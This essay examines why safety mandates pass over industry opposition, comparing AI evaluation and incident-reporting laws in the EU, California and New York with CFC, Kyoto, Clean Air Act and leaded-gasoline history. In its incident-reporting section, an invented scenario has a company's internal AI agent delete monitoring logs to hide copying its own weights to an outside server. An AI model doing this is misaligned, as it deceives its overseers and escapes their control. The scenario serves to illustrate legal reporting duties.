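# When Legislatures Pass AI Safety Mandates over Industry Opposition: Evaluation and Incident Reporting

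## The question and the requirements it concerns

Legislatures sometimes impose safety duties on an industry over its opposition, and they have recently done so with artificial intelligence. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) to explain how they assess those models for dangerous capabilities and to report serious incidents to a public authority. Other bills with similar aims have failed.

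Why do some of these laws pass quickly, and others slowly or never? One answer is that an opposed law passes sooner when a cheap alternative exists and the law costs industry little, as people often say of limits on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A rival answer is that legislators act after a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that puts the problem on their agenda. A third is that such laws pass once part of the industry wants them, for instance because a law would bind competitors too.

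The first answer is the claim under test. Its terms "cheap alternative" and "sooner" can each mean several things, and the duties vary more than you would expect from their names.

### From a test to a published report

A mandate is a legal duty backed by a penalty, unlike a voluntary commitment. An evaluation requirement is a mandate for a developer to test an AI model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, or to have others test the model or audit the developer. Tamarack, a company invented for illustration, has two billion dollars in annual revenue and wants to release a new model in Europe and the United States in the spring of 2027.

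*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, models near the frontier whose failures could do damage across the EU) to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Its safety chapter was published under the names of Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other working-group chairs. Signing the Code is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a company may show compliance with the Act in other ways.

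During development, Tamarack runs lighter tests, often automated, at points it has fixed in advance, such as each time training passes a certain amount of computing power. It then carries out the full process, in which it must consider at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. For example, a biological test might show that novices with the model plan a dangerous experiment much better than novices without it. Tamarack would compare that result, with a safety margin, against risk tiers it has defined beforehand. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, such as filters on the model's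 answers, and assess the model again. Under the Code, it may go ahead only once it judges the risk acceptable.

Tamarack makes that judgement itself. By the day of release, it sends a Model Report to the European AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission. The report contains all the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the company's reasons for going ahead. If no independent outside evaluator took part, Tamarack has to justify the absence. The Office may accept the full report up to 15 business days late if it has received an interim version and thinks the company is acting in good faith. Tamarack has to publish only a summary, and only as far as publication is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The summary leaves out sensitive commercial material and anything that would weaken the safeguards.

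The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires a public transparency report on or before the day a model is released. This duty applies in full to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Tamarack must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has nearly the same wording.

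Neither state prescribes a particular test. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier draft, the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how they assess" catastrophic risks. The duty to test is enforced indirectly. Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses its models, and it faces a civil penalty if it departs from that framework, in California up to $1 million per violation. So if Tamarack's framework promises the biological test, skipping the test is a violation, but if the framework is vague, it is hard to say what would be. New York requires the description "in detail", which leaves somewhat less room for vagueness. This matters for any argument about cost, because a company that writes its own obligations partly determines its compliance costs.

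### From an incident to a filing

An incident-reporting requirement is a mandate to report specified safety failures to a public authority within a set time. Suppose Tamarack also uses its new model internally, as a programming agent. On Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer notices gaps in the monitoring logs. By Tuesday afternoon, her team has worked out that the model deleted the entries to hide that it had copied its weights (the trained model's numerical parameters) to an outside server. The incident was not part of a test, and it injured no one.

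This is probably reportable in all three places. California and New York share a list of "critical safety incidents", which includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Tamarack's lawyers could dispute that last condition. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives them less room for dispute because it counts a model's exfiltration of its own weights as a serious cybersecurity breach.

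The reporting deadlines differ. The New York State Senate's text gives 72 hours from when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, so the New York report is due on Friday afternoon. The Code gives five days from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so that report is due on Sunday. For other kinds of harm, the Code gives two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harms. California gives 15 days from discovery, so Tamarack has until 17 March. If the incident had posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states would have required a report to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

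The state filings need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it arose from internal use. Europe requires more from Tamarack, whose first report there must cover the chain of events, the harm, and what the company has done or intends to do. Tamarack must then send an update at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of its resolution. The Commission has published a template for these reports (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025). California and New York exempt the filings from their public-records laws, so the public would not see Tamarack's. Both states plan to publish annual reports with anonymised, aggregated information instead.

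Small changes to the scenario change the answer. If an outsider had stolen the weights and no harm had followed, the Code would still call for a report within five days. But under the California Legislature's definition, which New York copies, unauthorised access to weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If Tamarack had revenue of $400 million, both states would still require it to report a critical safety incident, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large frontier developers, so the duty is hardly a mandate for smaller companies.

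### What a cheap alternative is

When a law bans a product, the alternative is a substitute, another product or process that can replace it. For example, a manufacturer that may no longer use one solvent buys another. The cost is the difference in price plus the expense of switching. Once somebody sells the replacement, most of the industry can get it.

A duty to follow a procedure works differently, since Tamarack sells the same model whether or not the law makes it run a biological test. Existing practice, meaning the testing and reporting that companies already do voluntarily, takes the place of the substitute. The relevant measure is the net compliance cost, which is what the mandate costs a company beyond what it already spends, including delay, disclosure and legal exposure. If Tamarack would have run the test anyway, an order to run it adds little to that cost, though an order to publish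 the result might add a lot.

Existing practice also varies more between companies than a substitute on the open market usually does. The California and New York laws both include legislative findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers were disclosing enough. A company that already tests heavily and one that barely tests would face quite different compliance costs under the same statute.

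The term "evaluation requirement" can mislead because it covers laws that would demand very different amounts of change from developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who give outside assessors access to non-public information typically do so under bespoke contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A law that required some outside assessment on those terms would require little that is new, while one that took control of scope and publication away from the developer would require a great deal.

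Legislators can also accept a voluntary pledge instead of passing a law. This is easy to confuse with existing practice, because in both cases companies often publish frameworks and test their models. But existing practice makes a mandate cheaper to comply with and so, if cost decides, should speed its passage, whereas a pledge that legislators trust removes much of the reason for a mandate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, observed that many AI companies had published safety frameworks and that only time would tell whether real accountability followed. A legislator could take that as a reason to wait. The finding in the two state laws instead treated patchy voluntary disclosure as a reason to require it.

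The cost explanation is hard to test. If a law's quick passage is taken as evidence that existing practice made compliance cheap, and slow passage as evidence that pledges made the law seem unnecessary, then no outcome could count against the explanation. Checking it requires separate evidence of what legislators thought the voluntary testing was worth.

### Three intervals

Passage speed is the time from a bill's introduction, or from the event that prompted it, to its signature. A separate interval runs from signature to the date the duty applies.

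New York's law illustrates the first. Legislators introduced the RAISE Act on 5 March 2025, according to the krisyotam.com wiki's entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and the governor signed it on 19 December, 289 days later. California's SB 53 took 265 days, based on the dates in AGORA's *California SB 53*. The 24-day difference means little, because both legislatures open their sessions in January and hold many of their votes near the end, so a bill filed in January and one filed in March may well reach the floor at about the same time. The time from then on depends on the governor. California's governor signed 17 days after the Assembly's vote, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. New York's legislature finished in June, and more than half of the 289 days passed between its vote and the governor's signature.

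Counting days can also make lawmaking look faster than it was. The changes the governor negotiated to the RAISE Act needed a separate bill. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, dates that bill's introduction to 6 January 2026 and its signature to 27 March, 80 days later. But lawmakers filed it the day before the new session opened, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and most of the bargaining was over by then. A bill that revives a failed one can look fast for a similar reason, because the count restarts when the new bill is introduced. When comparing states, it seems safer to count how many sessions a proposal needed than how many days.

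The second interval, from triggering event to signature, avoids some of this, but someone has to choose the event. That is easy after a factory fire, but the findings in SB 53 cite an expert report, testimony at legislative hearings, and advances in AI capabilities, not a disaster. An analyst who already knows when a law passed can usually find some alarming event a few months earlier, and the only protection against this is to define a trigger before looking at the dates.

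The third interval doesn't measure how hard a law was to pass, but it does affect cost. New York's duties apply from 1 January 2027, more than a year after the first signature, and a company can use that time to prepare. In Europe, the duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, such as demanding access to a model or ordering its recall. A legislature can probably reduce some opposition by delaying duties or enforcement, which would make a law look less costly and quicker to pass when part of the burden had only been postponed.

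### The bills that never passed

All three intervals end when a bill is signed, so they cannot be measured for bills that fail. Enacted laws are easy to find and have dates, but studying them alone cannot explain why they passed and other proposals did not. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, briefly cite pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as rules that supported both innovation and public trust. These examples are a fair way to learn how good rules work, but they include no failed proposals for comparison.

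Studying only the bills that passed can hide the effect of cost. Suppose 20 bills would cost industry little and 20 would cost it a lot. Ten of the low-cost bills and two of the high-cost bills pass, each after exactly a year. Someone who studies only those twelve laws will conclude that cost made no difference, because they all took equally long. Someone who studies all 40 bills will see that half of the low-cost bills passed but only a tenth of the high-cost ones. Studying only the laws can also make cost appear to speed passage. If high-cost bills pass only in the panic after a disaster, the high-cost laws will have passed faster than the low-cost ones.

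The count therefore has to include bills that failed, either because a governor vetoed them, as California's governor did with SB 1047 in September 2024, or because they never left committee. It also has to include pending bills, with the months elapsed so far recorded as a minimum wait. Statisticians call these cases censored and keep them because dropping them would disproportionately remove the slowest bills.

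Bills also change on the way to passage. The RAISE Act originally had a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, and according to MultiState, the final deal replaced much of its text with language similar to California's. If sponsors reduce a bill's compliance costs until it can pass, enacted laws will look inexpensive to comply with whatever made them pass, and the low costs may result from the industry's opposition. The text as introduced is therefore the better measure of what the industry opposed.

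## The view that cheap substitutes and low costs speed passage

According to the cost explanation, a company has little reason to pay for a campaign against a law that will barely affect its finances, and legislators can vote for such a law without antagonizing the company. If industry opposition causes most of the delay in passing safety laws, then anything that lowers the cost of complying with a law should speed its passage.

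### When a company fights a bill

Suppose a bill has a probability *p* of passing if a company stays out of the debate, and a lower probability *q* if the company campaigns against it. The campaign costs *L*. The law, if it passes, imposes a net compliance cost of *C*. A company that cares only about money fights the bill when

(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *L*

The left side is the cost that the company can expect to avoid by campaigning. In an invented example, a $3 million campaign would cut a bill's chances of passing from 60% to 40%. If the bill bans a solvent that has no good replacement, and the ban would cost the company $100 million, the 20-point cut is worth $20 million and the company fights. If another firm sells a replacement for only slightly more, the ban might cost the company $10 million. The campaign is then worth $2 million, less than it costs, so the company stays out. The company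 would break even on the campaign if the ban cost it $15 million.

The firm that sells the replacement has the opposite interest. Suppose the ban would bring it $40 million in extra profit, so that its net compliance cost is minus $40 million. It has no reason to oppose the bill and may well campaign for it. If spending $3 million on that campaign raises the bill's chance of passing from 60% to 80%, the firm can expect a return of $8 million.

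If sponsors reintroduce a failed bill every session and its chance of passing stays the same, the average number of sessions it needs to pass is one divided by that chance. A bill that the company fights would then need 2.5 sessions on average, one that it ignores about 1.7, and one that the seller of the replacement supports 1.25.

How the cost is spread among companies matters as well as the total. Ten companies that each face a cost of $10 million together have as much at stake as one company that faces $100 million. None of the ten would pay for the campaign alone, but a trade association could charge each of them $300,000 and leave them all better off.

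The formula does not explain *p*. A low cost can keep companies from lowering a bill's chances, but something else must explain why those chances started at 60% rather than 5%.

### CFCs, from hypothesis to treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are the usual example of the cost explanation. General Motors' laboratories discovered them in the 1920s. They were cheap, nontoxic refrigerants, and manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, clean electronic parts and blow insulating foam. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that by the mid-1970s the American chemical company DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. The forum post *What does it take to ban a thing?* quotes an account that says eighteen companies made most of the world's CFCs in the early 1980s and that CFCs were 3% of DuPont's total sales. DuPont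 may still have had a lot at stake, because the formula uses dollars and 3% of a very large company's sales can be a large sum.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light, and researchers had estimated in 1971 that a 1% loss of ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

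A senior DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was purely speculative, and the company asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. Those figures measured the total size of the industries, not the much smaller cost of switching to substitutes.

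The resistance failed, at least for spray cans. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Sunstein, reports that American consumers cut their purchases of aerosols by more than half. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFC propellants, and other large consumer-products companies followed. Oregon banned the propellants. In 1977 Congress authorised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate substances that might damage the stratosphere, and in 1978 the agency used a separate law on toxic substances to ban CFC propellants in nonessential aerosols.

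The ban cost the public little, because people could do without spray cans or buy cans with a different propellant. But it put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and the company's spokesman complained that the schedule left it "without a short-term replacement". The ban went through even though DuPont, the largest producer, had no substitute to sell. By then, much of the market for CFC propellants had disappeared. The EPA was in large part ordering companies to do what Johnson Wax and others had begun to do voluntarily, which makes the 1978 ban an early case of existing practice reducing the cost of a mandate.

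American producers now had more factories than they needed, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for over a decade. European companies kept selling CFCs for aerosols, and the Americans lost an estimated 20% of the world market. DuPont's chemists had identified several replacements for the remaining uses by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend its rules to those uses, DuPont helped organise producers and users into a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The proposal stalled with little effort from the lobby, because new scientific reports cut the forecast of ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4% and the Reagan administration disliked new regulation. DuPont then stopped paying for research on alternatives.

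In 1983, the US government began to support an international ban on CFC aerosols. The ban would have required nothing new of American producers, but they objected vigorously, partly because they feared that further controls would follow. A company's net compliance cost, *C*, is hard to measure because it has to include the cost of later laws that the company expects the first one to make more likely. A bill with low direct costs may therefore still look expensive to the people deciding whether to fight it.

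In 1985 British scientists discovered that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. The following June, two DuPont scientists began a review and concluded that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. One of them and the Alliance's director also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 the Alliance endorsed an international limit on production, and DuPont followed.

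DuPont said that it had followed the science in deciding to support limits on CFCs. But it changed its position a year before aircraft measurements tied the Antarctic ozone loss to chlorine, while scientists were still arguing about whether the causes were natural. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, put more weight on money. CFCs had become barely profitable. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few firms had the chemical engineering to make them. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners could bear the higher price because the coolant was a small part of the cost of the machine. But nobody would pay it while CFCs remained on sale, so DuPont needed governments to take them off the market. Sunstein calls the company's reasons unclear, though he also thinks that public relations and the prospect of new markets both played a part.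 The commercial explanation seems to me stronger, because it explains why DuPont insisted that its European competitors accept limits too.

DuPont had become the firm selling the replacement, which matters for the view that cheap substitutes and low costs speed passage.

Negotiators from more than sixty countries met in Montreal in September 1987. The United States had proposed cutting CFCs by 95% and the Europeans had proposed a freeze. The two sides settled on a 50% cut by 1998. DuPont supported the treaty but still maintained that the science justified only a limit on production. It preferred a diluted international agreement to a stricter American law, much as other companies prefer federal preemption to strict state laws. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 14 March 1988, and later that month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

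The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone, about two years after the discovery of the Antarctic hole, and one year after DuPont changed its position. Whether people credit the treaty to the shock of the discovery or to DuPont's interests probably depends on which event they start counting from.

A comparison with Britain gives better evidence that cost mattered. Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest CFC producers, still had its aerosol market, and CFC exports earned the country substantial foreign currency. The British government led the opposition to strict controls. British and American officials had access to the same atmospheric research, so the research alone cannot explain why they disagreed. By 1990 ICI had seen that it could make money from replacements, and the European Community was calling for a complete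 phaseout. However, the European public was also less worried about ozone, so cost may not account for the whole difference.

### Montreal and Kyoto

Sunstein extends the argument from companies to countries. He says the United States embraced the Montreal Protocol but rejected the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases because Montreal looked like a very good bargain for Americans and Kyoto looked like a bad one. His figures for Montreal come from the EPA, and those for Kyoto from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

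| Estimated effect on the United States | Montreal (billions of 1985 dollars) | Kyoto (billions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits if all parties comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |
| Benefits if the United States complies alone | 1,373 | 0 |

The EPA expected ozone loss to cause more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165, and it expected the Montreal Protocol to prevent most of them. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that the Kyoto Protocol, which set no limits for China or India, would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Sunstein claims that senators had a rough sense of these magnitudes, even if they had not read these studies. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action on ozone, and ten years later it voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

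The comparison is weaker evidence about cheap substitutes than people often suppose, because on these figures the difference in benefits decided which treaty was worth signing. If the two treaties' costs had been swapped, Montreal's benefits would still have been eleven times its $325 billion cost, and Kyoto would still have cost $21 billion to return $12 billion. The two columns use dollars of different years, but inflation between 1985 and 1990 was too low to change either result. Cost could still have affected how hard industry fought, and Sunstein does say that Montreal's low price dampened resistance.

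Nobody knew what Kyoto would cost, either. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated $91 billion if countries could trade emission permits worldwide and $852 billion if they could not trade effectively. An early Clinton administration analysis predicted that the average family's energy bill would rise by $70 to $110 a year, whereas an industry-funded study predicted a loss of $2,700 per household. Legislators see competing estimates of *C*, some from companies with a reason to exaggerate it.

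Three published replies challenge Sunstein's account. In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, Magraw, a US government official from 1992 to 2001, denies that any commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis did much to shape Kyoto policy. He points instead to Congresses hostile to regulation, an administration with ties to the oil industry and a dislike of international law, and the two-thirds Senate majority that a treaty needs. This is useful testimony about how officials made decisions, but it explains the Bush administration's position better than it explains the 95 to 0 vote, because that vote took place under President Clinton and no Democrat dissented. Ties to the oil industry are also one way compliance costs influence politics.

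Orszag, who then directed the Congressional Budget Office, and Dinan, who advised it on climate policy, wrote *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*. They accept that perceived costs and benefits matter, but object that the damage estimates replace an uncertain chance of catastrophe with a much smaller but certain loss. Someone who sees emission cuts as insurance might value the benefits at far more than $12 billion, and so could favour an agreement even if its costs had not changed.

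The third critic, the sociologist of science Grundmann (2012), wrote *Ozone Histories of Convenience* in response to a newspaper article in which Sunstein repeated the argument. Grundmann thinks cost-benefit analysis did not decide even the Montreal case. He credits a coalition of atmospheric scientists, the EPA, the State Department and other agencies, which prevailed despite White House resistance. Sunstein's article quotes a high-level participant who called a cost-benefit study by the president's economic advisers a "major break" in the dispute. The two accounts could both be right if the study settled an argument inside the administration that the coalition had forced it to have.

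In 1994, the political scientists Sprinz and Vaahtoranta compared a larger group of countries in *The Interest-based Explanation of International Environmental Policy*. They classified countries by how vulnerable they were to a pollutant and how much it would cost them to reduce it (the abatement cost), then applied the scheme to the negotiations on ozone and on acid rain in Europe. They expected vulnerable countries with low abatement costs to push for strict rules, and countries with high costs and low vulnerability to stall. Countries where both are high fall somewhere in between.

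The remaining countries, those with low costs and low vulnerability, are "bystanders" with no strong reason to resist a treaty or to want one. Likewise, a low *C* in the formula removes an opponent without adding a supporter. The classification fit several countries' policies, but it counted West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, and both came to support large reductions by the end of the negotiations.

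### Did the substitutes come first?

If governments restricted CFCs because substitutes were cheap, the substitutes, or at least good evidence that they were coming, should have existed before the restrictions. Grundmann writes that substitutes "became quickly available" once the treaty existed, whatever had led to it, and that within years countries had cut CFCs by more than their first targets required. On this account, people learned of the low cost largely after the treaty. At the time, however, European producers suspected that American companies had already developed substitutes in secret and wanted a law to help sell them.

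Maxwell and Briscoe's chronology falls between the two. DuPont knew of candidate chemicals by the end of the 1970s, but it shelved the research and had made only limited progress by 1986. The industry then conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years. Bringing them to market would take hundreds of millions of dollars. So for many uses, negotiators in 1987 had only a believable forecast of a substitute.

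Some of the replacements that most reduced demand came from outside DuPont. Electronics companies had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC that was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining business. They switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont's product. An environmental manager at one of them said his industry expected a ban eventually and preferred to move at its own pace. Here the law, or the expectation of it, produced the cheap alternative.

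Congress had gone further in 1970 with the Clean Air Act Amendments, the best-known example of a technology-forcing law, meaning one that sets a standard no affordable technology yet meets. The amendments required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% in 1975 models, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. McGarity (1994) recounts in *Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation* that the EPA soon became convinced that only the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that turns pollutants into less harmful gases, could meet the requirements.

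In 1973, after a federal appeals court made it reconsider an earlier refusal, the EPA gave carmakers an extra year to meet the deadlines. More delays followed, and in 1977 Congress moved the final standards for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide to 1980 and 1981 and weakened the standard for nitrogen oxides. To meet interim limits, manufacturers still fitted converters to most new American cars from the 1975 model year.

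This is a serious counterexample to the claim that low cost must precede passage, because Congress passed the law before anyone could comply cheaply. Cost became an argument for delay after passage, so it explains when the duties took effect better than it explains the vote. Congress also saw limits to what it could force carmakers to do. McGarity notes that environmentalists wanted to ban the internal combustion engine in the early 1970s, but Congress and the EPA would not risk the turmoil that would follow if carmakers failed to produce another engine.

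The EPA's pesticide decisions in the same decade give the cost explanation mixed support. As the explanation predicts, the agency banned DDT when it could name substitutes that cost slightly more, and it allowed continued use of chlordane against termites because its staff doubted that industry could find a replacement quickly. But the agency also agreed to phase out mirex, a fire ant poison, over two years, even though the only registered alternative was chlordane, which it was already trying to restrict. Four companies applied to register new products well within the two years. However, mirex had lost its main defender by then, because its sole manufacturer had decided to leave the pesticide business and had sold the factory to the state of Mississippi for one dollar.

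### Leaded gasoline

The second problem was that lead in gasoline ruins converters. Refiners added lead because it was a cheap way to raise octane, which keeps fuel from igniting too early. In the early 1970s about 90% of American gasoline contained it. The EPA required service stations to sell an unleaded grade. Separately, on health grounds, it ordered refiners to reduce the lead in all their gasoline to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon by 1979, a deadline it later moved to 1982.

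The limits then tightened quickly. *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption* (Kerr and Newell, 2001) reports that the EPA limited lead to 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline in 1982, 0.5 grams during 1985 and 0.1 grams from 1986. A complete ban followed in 1996. From late 1982 to the end of 1987, refineries could also trade the right to use lead. If one refinery can remove a gram of lead for one cent and another for five, the first can remove an extra gram and sell its right to the second for three cents. Each is then two cents better off, and the total amount of lead stays the same.

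Kerr and Newell studied 378 refineries from 1971 to 1995 to see when they installed isomerisation units, which raise octane without lead. The technology was new in the early 1970s, and by the mid-1980s analysts expected it to supply around 40% of the extra octane refiners needed. Stricter lead limits led more refineries to install it. While trading lasted, refineries with low compliance costs became more likely to adopt it relative to those with high costs, which is consistent with trading directing investment to where it was cheapest.

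Removing lead raised the cost of making gasoline, but a refinery that had already bought the necessary equipment had less to lose from the next limit. McGarity reports that the major refiners had retooled to make unleaded gasoline almost exclusively by the early 1980s. When the Reagan administration invited companies to suggest rules for repeal, small refiners and the manufacturers of the lead additive responded, and the EPA considered dropping the limits altogether. It tightened them instead, after an outcry from environmental and civil-rights groups and a national survey showing that lead in people's blood had declined along with the use of leaded gasoline.

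The EPA created some of the opposition itself. Its rules had exempted small refiners, and while the deadline was on hold, new companies formed to exploit the exemption by blending cheap imported gasoline with leaded fuel, and they then had a business to defend. The delay therefore added opponents, although delay can also make a law easier to pass, as the previous section suggested.

### Predicted and actual costs

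Individual cases like these are easy to select to support a chosen conclusion. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) offers a broader check by comparing regulators' cost forecasts with actual costs for 25 environmental and occupational safety rules. Regulators overestimated the total direct cost of 12 rules and underestimated that of 6.

Harrington and colleagues found some support for the idea that industry finds cheaper ways to comply once it has to. Where each unit of pollution reduction cost less than forecast, they wrote in their journal article, unexpected innovation seemed to be an important reason, especially for rules that used economic incentives. But many of the errors in total cost arose because the rules reduced pollution by less than regulators expected. Suppose a forecast says a rule will remove 100 tons of a pollutant at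 $1,000 a ton, for a total of $100,000. If companies remove only 70 tons at the same unit price, the total is $70,000. The rule looks cheaper than predicted without any innovation, and the public gets a smaller reduction in pollution than it was promised. Incomplete compliance was one cause of such shortfalls, and uncertainty about what would have happened without the rule was another.

Like a study of only enacted laws, the sample leaves out proposals that died, including any that looked too expensive but would have been cheap. It also doesn't show whether rules with low forecast costs passed faster.

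Average ratios can also mislead. If regulators forecast twice the true cost of one rule and half the true cost of another, they have erred by the same factor in each direction. Yet the average ratio of forecast to actual cost is 1.25, which looks as if they usually overestimate. The counts of 12 and 6 avoid this problem, but with so few rules they are only modest evidence of a general tendency.

The lobbying formula depends on the forecast cost, not the actual cost, because a company decides whether to fight a law before it knows what the law will cost. If forecasts tend to run high, companies will fight some laws that would have cost them little. An analyst who explains a law's passage by its low eventual cost is using information that nobody had at the time.

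### Cause and effect in both directions

Low cost seems to help a law pass, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that resistance weakens when the companies best placed to block a law expect it to cost them little or earn them money. DuPont and ICI changed position at different times, each as its own prospects changed. A law can pass before a substitute is ready. In 1987 a believable forecast of one was enough, and in 1970 Congress acted with even less.

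A new law is often expected to cost little because of earlier laws or the threat of them. The aerosol ban left American producers with less to lose from a treaty, the threat of further regulation helped change DuPont's position in 1986, and early limits on lead prepared the large refiners for stricter ones. Low costs can therefore result from one law and help another pass, but they cannot explain how the first law in such a series passed.

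Most of these cases are also only indirect evidence about legislatures. The Montreal Protocol was a treaty, and agencies issued the aerosol ban and the lead limits under powers Congress had already granted. The 1970 Clean Air Act is the clearest example of a legislature imposing a new duty on a reluctant industry, and it fits the cost explanation worst.

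## The view that disasters and public attention decide

The lobbying formula predicts when a company will fight a bill, but it doesn't explain *p*, the bill's chance of passing if nobody fights it. A safety bill can sit in committee for years and then pass within weeks, even though its cost to industry has barely changed. Political scientists who study how issues reach legislatures usually explain this sudden change by attention. They argue that a disaster makes a neglected problem urgent, and that companies lose influence while the public is watching.

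### Kingdon's policy windows

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, published the best-known version of this idea in 1984. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, explains that he pictured policymaking as three "streams". The first is the problems that compete for policymakers' attention. The second is the proposals that people inside and outside government draft and refine, whether or not anyone has asked for them. The third is political conditions, such as the national mood. A proposal gets serious consideration when the streams meet in a "policy window", which is often brief. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs spend years promoting a favoured proposal, and when a window opens, they present that proposal as the answer to whatever problem opened the window.

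Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that solutions may have to exist before policymakers start paying attention, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out an answer. Most policy windows close without a policy change. If Kingdon was right, a disaster alone should seldom produce a law, and most laws passed quickly should draw on a proposal that somebody had already written.

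The theory is limited as an explanation of why mandates pass, because Kingdon wanted to explain which issues reach the agenda. Researchers extended his framework to final votes only later. DeLeo and his co-authors cite a 2016 review of more than 300 articles, which found that researchers used Kingdon's terms without shared definitions.

### Birkland's focusing events

A focusing event can open a window quickly. Kingdon used the term for crises, disasters, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad. His narrower 1998 definition, quoted in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026), requires the event to be sudden and relatively uncommon. It must cause harm, or reveal the possibility of greater harm to come, and the harm must fall on a particular area or community. Policymakers and the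 public must also learn of the event at the same time.

That last condition bears directly on business influence, because a company that learns of a problem first has time to prepare its account. Applied strictly, though, the definition excludes COVID-19. It also excludes many corporate scandals, and could exclude AI incidents, because the company usually knows before anyone else. Culpepper and colleagues therefore drop the requirements that harm be concentrated and that everyone learn of it together. This seems reasonable for scandals, but it makes it even easier to pick a trigger after the fact.

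### Why attention weakens business

The part of this argument about industry opposition comes from the political scientist Pepper Culpepper. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), he summarises his finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue. Politicians defer to companies' expertise and settle matters with them in private when few voters care, but they can lose votes by siding with a company when many do. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper adds that the public's attention is finite, so voters discipline business on only a few issues.

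In the formula, public attention shrinks *p* − *q*, the amount by which a campaign reduces a bill's chances. The $3 million campaign against the solvent ban was worth $20 million because it cut the bill's chances by 20 points. If it could cut them by only two points after a disaster, it would be worth $2 million, less than its price, and the company would not run it even though compliance would cost the same. An expensive law can therefore pass with little resistance if the public is angry enough.

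Some evidence supports this mechanism. According to American Affairs, the political scientist Mark A. Smith examined well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce had taken a position and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. But voters often notice the issues on which business unites, so his finding is weaker evidence about a single company fighting an obscure technical bill.

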